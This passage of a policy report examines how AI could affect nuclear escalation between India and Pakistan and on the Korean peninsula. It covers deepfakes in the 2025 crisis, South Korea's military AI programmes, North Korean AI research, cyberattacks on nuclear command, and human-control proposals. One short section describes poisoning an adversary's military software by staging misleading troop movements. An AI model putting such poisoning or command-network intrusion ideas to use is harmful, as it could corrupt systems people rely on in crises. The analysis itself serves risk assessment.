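Kazmi's prediction about Pakistan's response looks too pessimistic as well. If Sanaullah is right, then while the missile was heading for Nur Khan, Pakistan faced almost exactly the situation Kazmi describes, and it did not use nuclear weapons. Kazmi also wants Pakistan to develop matching systems, which would leave Indian radar officers with the same problem.

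### Hoaxes, deepfakes and poisoned data

On 28 November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened an imminent attack. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a week later that the country had gone on high alert. The caller was an al-Qaeda operative in a Pakistani jail, according to Yusuf and Zeb, and the confusion lasted for hours until the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the call was a hoax. Some participants at SIPRI's Colombo workshop doubted that terrorists would use AI to provoke a war between nuclear powers, but the 2008 caller had already tried something similar by telephone.

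The hoax worked without AI because Pakistan had no quick and trusted way to ask India whether the call was real. Voice cloning would make such a hoax easier to attempt and harder to detect, because a familiar voice would no longer prove who was calling. Meegoda describes another version, in which a militant group launches a cyberattack on a civilian or military site and the targeted state blames its rival.

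Roy is more concerned about attacks on the software itself. Spoofing feeds a false signal to a working system, while data poisoning corrupts its training beforehand. If Indian software learns from records of Pakistani troop movements, Pakistan could try to poison that data without hacking anything, by staging misleading movements for years.

Pakistan would want the software to miss its launchers, not to warn India of an attack that wasn't coming. But software that has learned the wrong pattern can make either mistake. Data poisoning is a plausible risk, though neither Roy nor Sial gives a South Asian example of it.

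### Reading the crisis of February 2019

Directly after a warning about deepfakes, Sial writes that the Pulwama crisis demonstrated how the manipulation of information can lead to escalation. She cites *The Pulwama Crisis* (2019) by Moeed Yusuf, who later became Pakistan's national security adviser. Yusuf describes governments that misread each other and doesn't mention deepfakes or AI. India assumed that Pakistan would absorb an air strike, as it had in 2016. Pakistan took US statements of support for India as encouragement for an Indian attack, and when Washington was slow to arrange a phone call, some Pakistanis wondered whether the delay was meant to give India time to strike.

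There was some manipulation, but it came from the Indian government boasting about its own success. India said its strike had killed a very large number of militants, but according to independent accounts it did little damage. Yusuf argues that this boasting led to political pressure once Pakistan had captured the pilot, and that India had reason to escalate further. It reportedly considered firing missiles. The episode therefore gives some support to Sial's general claim, but it is not evidence about AI. Yusuf also judged that the risk of nuclear war had stayed extremely low.

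### Reading the crisis of May 2025

The evidence from 2025 is much better because people circulated AI fakes during the fighting. On 8 May a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) found that it was real footage of a news conference with fabricated material spliced in. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the video to Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, who found that the voice was AI-generated and did not match the lips. BOOM's finding is more credible because BOOM is an Indian outlet and the fake flattered India.

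Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, told reporters that only the Urdu dialect and some mispronounced words showed that the video was fake (RNZ, 2025). It reached mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it. Dad believes it succeeded in hurting Pakistani morale. Other fakes showed the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers admitting defeat, according to South Asian Voices.

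Much of the false information in the crisis did not require AI. Television channels reported that India had invaded Karachi, and several outlets used footage of a 2023 drill to illustrate a supposed naval attack on the city's port. The Indian government's record, PIB's *List of Fact Checks since beginning of Operation Sindoor*, begins with an old video that people were sharing as footage of a missile strike on Delhi airport. The British think tank BASIC describes deepfakes as a prominent disruptor in the crisis, but South Asian Voices says disinformation still usually relies on conventional tactics. These examples fit the South Asian Voices description better.

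Both governments made it harder to check information. India blocked thousands of accounts on X and temporarily blocked The Wire, an Indian news site that had reported a Pakistani claim about a downed jet. Pakistan banned YouTube channels run from India.

Whether any of this brought nuclear war closer is a matter of judgement. In the SIPRI paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) says AI-enabled disinformation could easily have led to an extended conflict, with a direct nuclear confrontation possible. SIPRI said in 2025 that strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". ThePrint's headline, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*, made a nuclear crisis sound closer than SIPRI's sentence did. Neither Wan nor South Asian Voices identifies a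 military decision that fake content changed.

The clearest documented effect of false information was that it took up the Indian military's time. Wan cites General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, who said the military had spent 15 per cent of its time countering fake news.

False news could do more harm when it coincides with a false alarm. In the worked example, the chance of attack during a crisis is 1 in 100, and an alarm is real half the time. If fabricated reports persuaded leaders that the chance was already 1 in 10, they would judge the same alarm 92 per cent likely to be real. False reports about their own cities would be unlikely to fool leaders for long, because they can telephone those cities to check. A convincing fake recording of an enemy general announcing his side's next move would be much harder to check before a missile landed.

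## South Korean assessments: AI in the South's own surveillance and strike forces

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has better AI than North Korea. North Korea works on AI too, but Yoon Hun-hee (2025), in *North Korea's Cyber-AI National Strategy in the Kim Jong Un Era*, finds that it lacks energy and hardware and that its closed networks leave it short of data. North Korea has also failed to put its four planned reconnaissance satellites into orbit, so it can't choose targets for itself, according to *Assessment of North Korea's Military Activity in 2025* (2025) by Yang Uk, a military analyst at the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul.

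Besides the US nuclear umbrella, South Korea relies on its own conventional three-axis system. Under Kill Chain, the South would find and destroy North Korean missiles before launch. Korea Air and Missile Defense would intercept any that were launched, and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would answer an attack with a large missile salvo. In *Defense Innovation 4.0*, the Ministry of National Defense promises to make the system "intelligent" with AI and to expand it "to an overwhelming extent".

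Pakistani analysts such as Sial fear a neighbour's technology, whereas South Koreans who raise the same alarm are worrying about their own country's forces.

### The picture in 2019

Hwang Ji-Hwan wrote in Saalman's East Asian volume that South Korea was only starting to use machine learning in its military and lagged behind other countries. He blamed a lack of investment, too little training data, weak cooperation between the military and industry, and a slow bureaucracy that sometimes rejected new technology outright. The government and companies were interested in Project Maven, the US programme that uses software to sort drone video, but could not build an equivalent. The defence ministry had smaller projects, such as an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle called Gyun-Ma. Hwang still expected South Korea to catch up soon because of its strength in information technology.

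In 2017 the South Korean army announced a drone unit, Dronebot Jeontudan, whose main task was to watch the North's nuclear and missile sites. It could also launch swarm attacks in a war. Su Fei, a Chinese researcher at SIPRI, argued that the unit might undermine the North's nuclear deterrent, depending on how well it worked.

She also saw good reasons for Seoul to want drones. They can be used to observe steep mountain terrain, which could reduce miscalculation in a conflict, and they let the South answer a non-nuclear provocation without risking lives. She cautiously concluded that technical limits kept the effect on nuclear risk small for both Koreas.

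Su's argument resembles Sial's, but a drone unit is a weak example of the threat. Drones would have to cross defended airspace to watch a missile base far inland, and doing so in peacetime would itself be a provocation. Satellites, drones and missiles that share data through one command system would worry Pyongyang more, and South Korea has since started building one.

### What South Korea has fielded and budgeted

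*South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi 2026) gives the fullest account of what has changed. Suon Choi is a research fellow at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses and has served on defence ministry advisory committees, so she is close to the programme her APLN brief describes.

Front-line South Korean units such as the 22nd Infantry Division already use AI to analyse surveillance footage along the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip that separates the two Koreas, where it replaces or supports human sentries. The army has upgraded its tactical command network so that crewed and uncrewed vehicles can later work together. Work has also begun on adding AI to the system through which South Korean and US commanders run combined operations. The software would analyse the situation and support commanders' decisions, and the military wants it working by 2029.

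Set against Hwang's list, the changes look like this:

| Obstacle in 2019 | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Investment | 142.7 billion won in 2026 for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and self-driving vehicles, four times the 2025 figure |
| Data | A plan for five secure sites where companies can work on military data without identifying details |
| Cooperation with industry | A contract worth 93.7 billion won for Hanwha Systems to upgrade the combined command system |
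| Bureaucracy | A new deputy minister and a defence AI planning bureau since January 2026, with a chief AI officer to follow |
| Laws | A plan to pass a defence AI act by mid-2026 |

The last row matters because South Korea had no clear legal basis for using AI in defence, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*. *Korea's AI Action Plan*, which the government issued in February 2026, makes AI-based defence one of its 12 strategic areas.

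The sums are still modest. The 142.7 billion won is about 2.4 per cent of the 5.84 trillion won defence research budget and about 0.2 per cent of the whole defence budget of 65.8 trillion won. Other budget lines also fund some AI, including a future technology project that received 349.5 billion won, roughly 40 per cent more than in 2025.

Choi says in her brief that the government will spend over 3 trillion won by 2027, but that sum covers ten technologies, including advanced materials, and the news story she cites is about a separate public investment fund. The "500,000 war drones" she mentions probably refer to a ministry plan to train that many soldiers to operate drones.

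Most of the AI that would help South Korea choose and hit targets is not yet in service. The arms maker LIG Nex1 aims to finish software in 2027 that analyses reconnaissance in real time and issues commands. The ministry wants an "AI staff officer" by 2028, though KIST's *Defense Tech News & Issue* (2025) already reported on an AI staff tool called "kill web matching". Hanwha's weapon that searches for targets in flight and then releases attack drones is expected in 2029, and Korea Aerospace Industries plans an AI pilot for fighter jets after 2030. Hwang's forecast that the country would catch up is coming true, but in 2026 the AI in daily use is mostly for border surveillance.

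### Fewer soldiers and a stronger North

For many South Korean defence analysts, the main concern about AI is that the country needs more of it. In *Expanding the Alliance Comes Before OPCON Transfer* (2025), Yang writes that South Korea's forces have shrunk from 600,000 to 450,000 and will fall to about 350,000 by 2040, while North Korea has more than 1.2 million troops. About 70 per cent of the defence budget goes on pay and upkeep. He complains that Seoul invests too little in AI and unmanned systems to make up for the loss of soldiers.

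Yang also thinks the North is getting more dangerous. *Urgent Need to Prepare for the North's Nuclear–Conventional Combination* (Yang, 2026) describes tests of electromagnetic attack and of carbon-fibre bombs that disable power grids. Yang says the North is changing from an army that has nuclear weapons into one that uses them. He expects the North to paralyse the South's command system, exhaust its air defences with cheap drones and rockets, and then attack with missiles and tanks.

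Choi names both pressures and adds the planned transfer of wartime operational control (OPCON), the authority to command South Korean forces in a war, which a US general now holds. She says the goal is 2028. By September 2026 the two allies were in the second of the transfer's three stages, which checks whether the combined forces are fully capable, and Seoul still hoped to agree on a target year that autumn, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister nominee vows to seek OPCON transfer* (2026). If the transfer happened in 2028, a South Korean general would take command a year before the AI-equipped command system was due.

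In *OPCON Transfer: Are We Ready for What Follows?* (2026), Yang raises a broader objection to a quick transfer. He argues that buying equipment and passing exercises would not prepare South Korea to run a war, because its officers would also have to handle target selection, crisis management and escalation control. Both he and Choi recognize that people with faster tools still have to learn when to stop, though Yang is much more enthusiastic about military AI than Choi seems to be.

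The troop shortage is a good reason to put AI cameras on the border fence, where they pose no threat to a missile base 200 kilometres to the north. It is a much weaker reason to use AI in Kill Chain, where the technology is meant to help forces strike sooner and with fewer mistakes. The ministry's budget line covers both uses, so the growth in spending is a poor measure of how much more threatened North Korea should feel.

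### How Southern AI could prompt an early launch

Choi's main nuclear worry is that North Korea may use nuclear weapons prematurely if it believes South Korea's AI-equipped three-axis system could destroy its arsenal before or after launch and it has little time to decide. The argument has four premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

**AI shortens the time between finding a missile and striking it.** For Kill Chain, Choi lists drones, ground robots, and software that identifies and tracks targets and can handle several at once. The goal is to decide faster and with fewer errors. Her evidence that the military is pursuing this includes a 2022 article in the military's own newspaper, so it shows what the military wants better than what it can do. Still, the projects due between 2027 and 2029 all have the same goal.

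**Under its public Kill Chain policy, Seoul plans to strike before North Korea can launch.** Some officers want to make this more explicit. Lieutenant Colonel Jihwan Jeong, for example, wrote a staff-college paper called *The Necessity of Preemptive Kill Chain Operations Using the F-35* (2024). In *The Direction of the Three-Axis System* (2023), Cha Du-hyeogn and Yang urge Seoul to develop the weapons, operational skills and command system to use the three axes at once in a real crisis.

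**Pyongyang fears losing its arsenal or its leaders.** Jeong Yeon-hong, in slides for a South Korean conference, says the North worries that a pre-emptive strike by South Korea and the United States would disarm it. Junghyun Yoon (2026) applies this to AI in the journal *Peace Studies*, arguing that AI-aided conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces leave less time to decide, make signals harder to read and increase the incentive to strike first. Yoon says this creates "asymmetric fear" in a new nuclear power such as North Korea, which faces a technologically superior enemy.

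The timing weakens the AI part of this claim, because North Korea adopted its law on the first use of nuclear weapons in September 2022, when South Korea had little military AI in service. Kill Chain may well have frightened Pyongyang without AI, and AI may now make that fear worse, but AI can't have started the fear.

**North Korea responds by dispersing its weapons, delegating control or firing early.** The evidence is strongest for delegation. In *North Korea's New Nuclear Posture and South Korea's Response*, Seo Dong-gu finds that the 2022 law provides for conditional delegation of nuclear control, and judges the threat of a first strike on the South to be "more than a bluff". Jeong Yeon-hong expects Pyongyang to give commanders of nuclear units the authority to fire. If ten commanders had that authority and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly firing in a crisis, the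 chance of at least one mistaken launch would be almost 10 per cent.

Dispersal is safer than either of the other responses, but as in Pakistan's case, the other side may mistake it for preparation to fire. The Kill Chain plan calls for the South to attack if it detects such preparation, so a false alarm from its software could lead to a strike as well as a defensive alert.

### The case for pre-emption and missile defence

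The usual South Korean answer is that these weapons prevent nuclear use, because North Korea gains nothing by firing its missiles if Seoul can destroy most of them on the ground, intercept many of the rest and retaliate heavily. The foreword to the Korean edition of *Counterforce in Contemporary U.S. Nuclear Strategy*, edited by Brad Roberts (2026), argues more generally that advanced non-nuclear weapons can now deter to some extent without nuclear ones, and that combining them with low-yield nuclear weapons could deny an enemy the chance to use its arsenal and limit the damage if it tried.

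Several analysts also reject the idea that fear drives the North's doctrine. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) argues that the arsenal began as protection for the regime but has become a tool for coercing neighbours and fighting a regional war. Jina Kim's *Strategic Stability on the Korean Peninsula* (2024) argues that the North is trying to cast a "nuclear shadow" over conventional conflict to keep the United States from intervening fully. Yang's *Defence Strategy against North Korean Nuclear Weapons and WMD* (2022) describes the 2022 law as the formal adoption of nuclear coercion. On this view, South Korean restraint would not make Pyongyang more restrained and might invite more pressure.

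A rough calculation with invented numbers helps separate the two arguments. It scores the outcomes for Pyongyang from 0 to 100, with no war worth 100. Let *p* be the probability Pyongyang assigns to an attack being on the way, *F* the value of firing first, and *S* the value of being struck first. Waiting is worth *pS* + 100(1 − *p*), so firing first looks better only if *p* is greater than (100 − *F*) ÷ (100 − *S*).

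| What Pyongyang believes | *F* | *S* | It fires first if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing first is nearly hopeless, but some missiles would survive a Southern strike | 10 | 5 | 95% |
| Southern AI would find almost every missile | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Southern AI would find almost every missile, and interceptors would stop most of those fired first | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| A single nuclear shot would make South Korea and the United States back down | 50 | 0 | 50% |

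Better targeting lowers the threshold by only five points, and better interceptors raise it again. The belief that a nuclear shot would make the allies back down lowers the threshold far more. The strong part of the South Korean reply is therefore its argument that defences and a credible promise to retaliate reduce what North Korea can hope to gain by firing first.

It is weak on *p*. Kill Chain cannot reassure Pyongyang that an attack isn't coming, because it requires the South to be ready to attack at short notice. Drones over missile bases, or public talk of pre-emption during a crisis, could push North Korea's estimate towards the threshold even if the South's software was poor. AI for missile defence looks like the safer investment for this reason. Choi describes it as software that predicts missile paths, assigns interceptors and filters out false alarms, and none of that requires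 South Korea to shoot first. (Sial's objection to Indian interceptors, that they could back up a first strike, applies here too.)

Watanabe Takeshi of Japan's defence research institute doubts that military superiority is decisive. His *North Korea's Coercive Strategy* quotes President Lee Jae-myung's remark in October 2025 that South Korea spends 1.4 times the North's GDP on defence. Watanabe replies that North Korea only needs to threaten destruction, not win a war. He argues that each crisis leaves more South Koreans worried that their own forces or the Americans are causing the danger, and that Pyongyang uses this worry in talks to get allied forces to pull back. A warning that Southern AI might provoke the North expresses this kind of worry. The warning could still be right, but Pyongyang has an interest in sounding more frightened than it is.

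The historical record does not show which side is right. *Opening a Path to Nuclear Disarmament*, a paper on the website of Hiroshima prefecture, observes that the peninsula has had no large-scale war for more than 70 years despite frequent clashes. This is consistent with deterrence, but for most of those years North Korea had no nuclear weapons and South Korea had no military AI. The same paper argues that the two Koreas' pre-emption doctrines feed an arms race and lower the threshold for nuclear use.

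The Pakistani scholar Malik (2026) argues in *Nuclear Faultlines and South Korea's Choices* that even the strongest deterrent depends on leaders having time to think, so Seoul should build crisis management around its deterrent. She says AI-enabled strikes in May 2025 showed that fighting can move faster than political decisions. The evidence from that conflict is weaker than she suggests, but her point about geography is sound, since the two Koreas have dense forces close together.

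### Choi's other risks and her remedies

Software that identifies and tracks targets helps both the attacker and the defender, so Choi does not think AI favours either in general. The three routes to conflict she describes do not depend on which side has the advantage.

- Imperfect software makes predictions less certain and could cause an escalation that nobody intended.
- Fast software could start the shooting sooner and leave less time to talk to the other side.
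- Networked weapons depend on a few hubs. South Korea or the United States could take a limited attack on one of them for an attempt to cripple the whole force, and respond too strongly.

The last risk is the most specific to Korea. If Yang is right that the North means to open a war by paralysing the South's command system, South Korean officers would have good reason to take the failure of a hub for the start of an attack. Seoul could lower this risk on its own by making sure that its forces can keep working when one part of the network fails. Choi's recommendations do not include this.

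She proposes instead that South Korea and the United States agree on safeguards for AI in their combined command, and that both maintain what crisis communications they can with Pyongyang. The safeguards are the most practical of her ideas because the allies can adopt them without the North's agreement. They should ideally do so before the new command software arrives in 2029. She also wants Seoul to use its role in international summits on military AI to set standards that put indirect pressure on the North, and to raise the subject in any future inter-Korean talks.

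Her most unusual suggestion is to use AI to calm a crisis. AI monitoring along the DMZ could provide accurate data, reduce false alerts and check that both sides are keeping their agreements without sending inspectors across the border. But the main agreement to monitor, the military accord of September 2018, has collapsed. AI cameras could still help South Korean commanders avoid overreacting to a false alert on their side of the border. They would do less to reassure North Korea, which would have to trust data from South Korean cameras.

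## North Korean AI, cyberattack and the US nuclear umbrella

South Korean and Japanese experts also ask how AI helps North Korea, and whether it could weaken the US nuclear umbrella over both their countries. They know very little about the North's military AI, so their assessments depend heavily on how far they can trust university papers, state media and the record of North Korean hackers.

### What the journals can show

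In 2019, Hwang Ji-Hwan called North Korea a "black box" and based his assessment of its AI on what it had made public. Its programmers had written an AI version of the board game go. Kim Il Sung University had a speech-recognition system, another institute had software for recognising faces and fingerprints, and Kim Chaek University of Technology had an interpreting program called Genius. A 2016 North Korean paper used a deep belief network, an early kind of deep learning, to recognise speech sounds. Hwang noted that the paper imitated the work of the Canadian researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had published the method ten years earlier.

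He concluded that the North was at an initial stage and well behind the South, but would probably have military AI in the near future. He based this partly on the North's rapid progress in cyber operations. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hacking requires different skills and far less computing power than training neural networks.

Su Fei found research closer to military use, including a 2018 paper on detecting network intruders with neural networks and others on robots that recognise obstacles. She thought the robotics work could improve the North's drones. But a North Korean drone found in the South in 2017 had no automatic landing system. The drone is better evidence than the papers because North Korea had used it.

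Later researchers have been just as cautious. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), by Hyuk Kim, says sanctions and secrecy make any estimate of the country's current AI ability "extremely speculative". Its main military example is a 2022 paper on a program that learns a war game by trial and error. The program earned rewards for winning, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. Kim calls these simulations embryonic.

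North Korea published 161 AI papers from 2017 to 2023, against about 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States, according to Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*. The count excludes North Korean journals, and 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) warns that the number of papers may not reflect technical ability.

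Yoon Hun-hee read some of the missing journals. Three issues from January 2025 contained 19 papers on AI and networks, mostly about subjects such as air pollution, speech and medical scans. One paper, on detecting small objects in images, would also be useful for drones. The papers use well-known foreign methods such as YOLO, which finds objects in pictures, and GANs, which generate pictures. Both methods first appeared between 2014 and 2016, so the published work was still roughly a decade behind, as it had been in Hwang's example. Yoon cautions that the papers are only one or two pages long and that military research stays secret.

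Papers like these prove that somebody in North Korea can use a method, but not that the army has a working system. Somebody may also be working on missile targeting even though no papers on it have appeared. The North's abilities could also move beyond what its journals show. Kim points out that researchers can adapt a model already trained abroad, or use computing power through a cloud service, which gets round sanctions on hardware. Access is still difficult, and a defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* names foreign exchanges, the internet and high-performance hardware as the main challenges.

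### From a software flaw to the umbrella

Su also argues, more alarmingly, that AI could help North Korea find "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in US and South Korean systems. Hackers could use these flaws to compromise nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and US extended deterrence might then lose its effectiveness. She makes this three-step argument in two sentences, and each step needs testing separately.

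**AI finds the flaw.** This is more believable now than in 2019, because AI systems now find unknown flaws in widely used software. But Su's examples don't show North Korea using AI this way. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which the United States blames on the North, used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and others had leaked. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier. In January 2019 hackers sent South Korean reporters malware in a fake press invitation, an attack that relied on deceiving people. South Korean experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* believe the North trains hackers with tools such as ChatGPT. That would make its hackers more capable, but it is a smaller claim than Su's.

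**Hackers compromise nuclear command.** This is the weakest step. Governments try to keep nuclear command networks separate from the internet, so hackers would need more than a flaw in ordinary software to get in. That separation can fail. In 2016, hackers reached the South Korean military's internal network and stole documents that, according to a South Korean lawmaker, included allied war plans. But South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so a break-in there could disrupt its conventional forces without stopping a US president from ordering a nuclear strike.

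SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) raises the same concern as Su's earlier essay. It warns that AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons could target NC3, and that they give technologically limited states new ways to disrupt a stronger opponent. The AI-equipped command system that South Korea and the United States want by 2029 will also give hackers more software to search for vulnerabilities.

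A secret break-in doesn't weaken the credibility of the US promise to retaliate until somebody reveals or uses it, and once North Korea reveals it, the United States can start fixing the vulnerability. A loss of credibility could also matter to South Korea while leaving North Korea deterred. Suppose Pyongyang would lose ten times as much from US retaliation as it could gain by attacking. Any chance of retaliation above 10 per cent should then deter it. If a cyberattack cut the chance from 90 to 60 per cent, the North would still be deterred, but South Koreans would face a 40 per cent chance that their ally would not respond.

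Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, made the same point about the Cold War when he said that deterring the Russians took 5 per cent credibility and reassuring the Europeans took 95. Su's chain is therefore more convincing as a threat to allies' confidence than as a way for North Korea to escape retaliation. North Korea might not need to break in at all, because it could falsely claim that it had, and the United States would struggle to disprove the claim without describing its own networks.

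### Cyberattacks meant to stop a launch

Su notes that Americans have discussed "left of launch" attacks, which would use cyber operations to stop a North Korean missile before it takes off. Such an attack would be a cyber counterpart to South Korea's Kill Chain, and it may be more dangerous than the attack Su fears from North Korea.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers its nuclear command system. Pyongyang could decide that a cyberattack qualifies. It might also mistake spying for sabotage, because an intruder has to break in much the same way to read messages as to block them. Saalman considers North Korea's fear of losing its leadership to a sudden strike arguably the most pervasive in the region. The arsenal has become more central to the state since then. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional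 Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) describes how the May 2026 amendments wrote into the constitution that nuclear weapons are central to the country's defence.

A left-of-launch attack could prevent a missile strike on Seoul. But the attackers couldn't be sure it had worked until North Korea tried to fire, and if Pyongyang discovered the intrusion in a crisis, it would have a reason to delegate launch authority or fire early. This danger has firmer support than Su's chain, because North Korea has published the rule that could trigger it. Nobody outside the country knows whether it has built an automatic system to carry out the rule.

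### Arie Koichi on extended deterrence

Arie Koichi, a lieutenant colonel at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, worries more about the nuclear forces of China, Russia and the United States than about hackers. He argued in 2019 that AI could make each side's retaliatory weapons easier to find, which would give all three a reason to strike first in a severe crisis. AI would help missile defences intercept North Korean missiles more efficiently, but it could also make China and Russia fear for their own missiles.

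Arie also considers AI that advises on nuclear decisions. He warns that such a system could make errors or be hacked, and that even one that worked properly might recommend using nuclear weapons to win a conventional standoff. He concludes that if these risks materialised, they would undermine extended deterrence for Japan and South Korea, and he wants both countries consulted.

Arie doesn't explain how the umbrella would weaken. The most likely reason is that defending an ally would carry a greater risk of nuclear war with China or Russia, so allies would doubt that Washington would accept it. Against North Korea alone, AI could strengthen the umbrella by helping the United States find and intercept the North's missiles. That would reduce the damage they could do to American cities and make the promise to defend Seoul easier to keep. However, Arie also says that North Korea might be tempted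 to use its missiles for fear of losing them. South Koreans could therefore have more reason to trust the umbrella but also face a higher risk of attack.

More recent Japanese work, such as Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi's brief listed on APLN's *Artificial Intelligence* page, deals instead with AI in Japan's defence planning and operational risk management.

### Nuclear-powered underwater weapons

Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, the two nuclear engineers in the SIPRI volume, warn about unmanned weapons that have both a nuclear warhead and a reactor for propulsion. Their main example is Russia's Poseidon, a 24-metre torpedo whose reactor would explode along with its warhead. They fear that its autonomous decisions would be unpredictable and its owner would struggle to control it after launch. Nobody could inspect or repair it on a long voyage, so corrosion or vibration might cause a radioactive leak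 without any attack.

The engineers compare a 300-kiloton warhead with a reactor that produces 10 megawatts of electricity and has run for a year. The two release about the same energy and produce similar amounts of fission products. But the reactor also builds up heavy elements such as plutonium, and they estimate that its radioactivity would last about 1,000 times longer than the warhead's, for over 100,000 years.

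The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the reactor has run for a year. The authors give Poseidon a range of 10,000 kilometres and a speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so its longest direct trip would take 54 hours. In that time, at the same power, its reactor would produce only about 0.6 per cent as much fission material as in a year. The estimate therefore fits a drone that patrols for months much better than one sent straight at a port. The authors call the estimate rudimentary because Russia has not disclosed the reactor's power or operating time.

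### The 2019 forecast and the Haeil tests

Su thought technical limits and sanctions made North Korea unlikely to deliver a nuclear weapon by unmanned vehicle in the near future. Less than four years later, in March 2023, the North said it had tested an underwater nuclear drone called Haeil, or "tsunami". According to DW's *North Korea tests underwater nuclear drone* (2023), it was meant to destroy naval groups and ports with radioactive waves. After a second test that April, DW reported that South Korea's military thought the claims were "likely exaggerated or fabricated".

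North Korea said the second drone, Haeil-2, had covered a simulated 1,000 kilometres in just over 71 hours and then set off a test warhead underwater (The Korea Times (2023)). At that speed, about 14 kilometres an hour, a drone from the North's east coast would need around 40 hours to reach Busan, South Korea's largest port, roughly 550 kilometres away. It would be too slow for a quick first strike, but it might survive an enemy's first strike if it was already at sea. It could also arrive after the two sides had agreed to stop fighting, and recalling it might be impossible because radio signals travel poorly through seawater.

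The North announced another test, of Haeil-5-23, in January 2024. South Korea's presidential office was considering whether the claim was "exaggerated and fabricated", according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea sees NK's claimed test of underwater nuclear attack drone* (2024). An official said the same was probably true of three tests claimed in 2023 (Asia News Network, 2024). According to Frontier India's *Kim Jong Un's Radioactive Tsunami Flop*, Seoul presumed that the weapon was something like a torpedo because the North had released no pictures and nobody was known to have built a reactor small enough for a torpedo less than a metre wide.

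The argument about the reactor makes Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun's fallout estimate largely irrelevant to Haeil, but the weapon could still be dangerous, because a torpedo with an ordinary motor could carry a nuclear warhead if the warhead was small enough. *North Korea's underwater drones mean additional defense costs for Seoul* (Jung, 2023) reported that South Korean analysts thought the North may have exaggerated but the allies should take the weapon seriously.

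Su's forecast therefore looks doubtful, though nobody has disproved it. North Korea clearly wants such a weapon, but no outsider has confirmed that one works with a real warhead. The tests also provide little evidence about AI, because a drone can follow a simple preprogrammed course without it.

### AI drones and Russian help

North Korea's claims about AI have mostly been about aerial drones. Kim Jong Un ordered that AI be used in drones in 2024. Yoon Hun-hee reports that in March 2025 Kim ranked drones and AI among the most important technologies in defence science. That September, Kim watched a test of attack drones and called for faster development of newly introduced AI (The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*).

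On 29 October 2026 Kim visited a drone exhibition and demanded "absolute superiority" in the technology. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) lists attack drones, multipurpose drones, cruise missiles and rocket launchers among the weapons in the demonstration. South Korea's Unification Ministry said the exhibition was the North's first devoted entirely to drones.

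ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) notes that no independent journalists attended and nobody could verify the official pictures. South Korea's military did detect about ten short-range ballistic missiles that day. Its sensors can confirm that a missile flew, but not whether a drone chose its own target or a person steered it. Yoon doubts that the North has the hardware and electricity to put AI into drones and robots.

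Russia could help with some of this. According to Yoon, the treaty the two countries signed in June 2024 encourages joint research on AI and information technology and has a separate article on information security. Russia had already given Kim five attack drones and a reconnaissance drone in 2023. North Korean troops who fought against Ukraine seem to have learned how to counter drones and send decoys ahead of missiles. RUSI, a British defence institute, adds that Russian cooperation has helped modernise the North's arms factories and that Pyongyang wants to build several types of AI-powered drone.

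There is less evidence that Russia has passed on AI itself. The director of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said that North Korea was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, but he called sanctions a major barrier (The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025)). Yoon points out that Russia trails the leading countries in AI, has trouble buying AI parts and has turned to China for help. Russia can therefore probably teach North Korea more about drone warfare than about AI. No public evidence shows that Russia has given the North software for finding targets or breaking into command networks.

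## Proposed remedies: human control, bans and confidence-building measures

Almost every government and expert in this debate wants people to keep control of nuclear weapons, but few of them explain what control requires. In Pakistan, for example, the commanders of the strategic forces hold the missiles and aircraft, while the Strategic Plans Division controls the warheads centrally, as Sial describes in Topychkanov's volume. This is one way of handling the "always–never dilemma", which is that nuclear weapons should always be available when leaders order their use but never available to anyone else. Pakistan's peacetime arrangement gives priority to preventing unauthorized access. In a crisis, it plans to make its weapons ready quickly, which gives priority to availability and lets more officers have access to a complete weapon. People control the weapons in both cases, so a call for human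 control doesn't distinguish the safer arrangement from the riskier one.

Sial also quotes a description of the support system at Pakistan's National Command Center as "fully automated". This probably refers to the round-the-clock display of strategic assets and not to any power to fire them. But according to the same description, the centre controls all deployments as well as monitoring them, and Topychkanov could not establish who built the system or how much AI it contains. Pakistan could truthfully say that a human is in control whether the software only draws a map or also shapes the prime minister's decisions by ranking threats or suggesting which launchers to move.

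### Three versions of human control

Governments have used at least three wordings, and they cover very different amounts of the nuclear command system.

| Wording | Who has used it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | China and the United States, November 2024; India, February 2026 | The final order |
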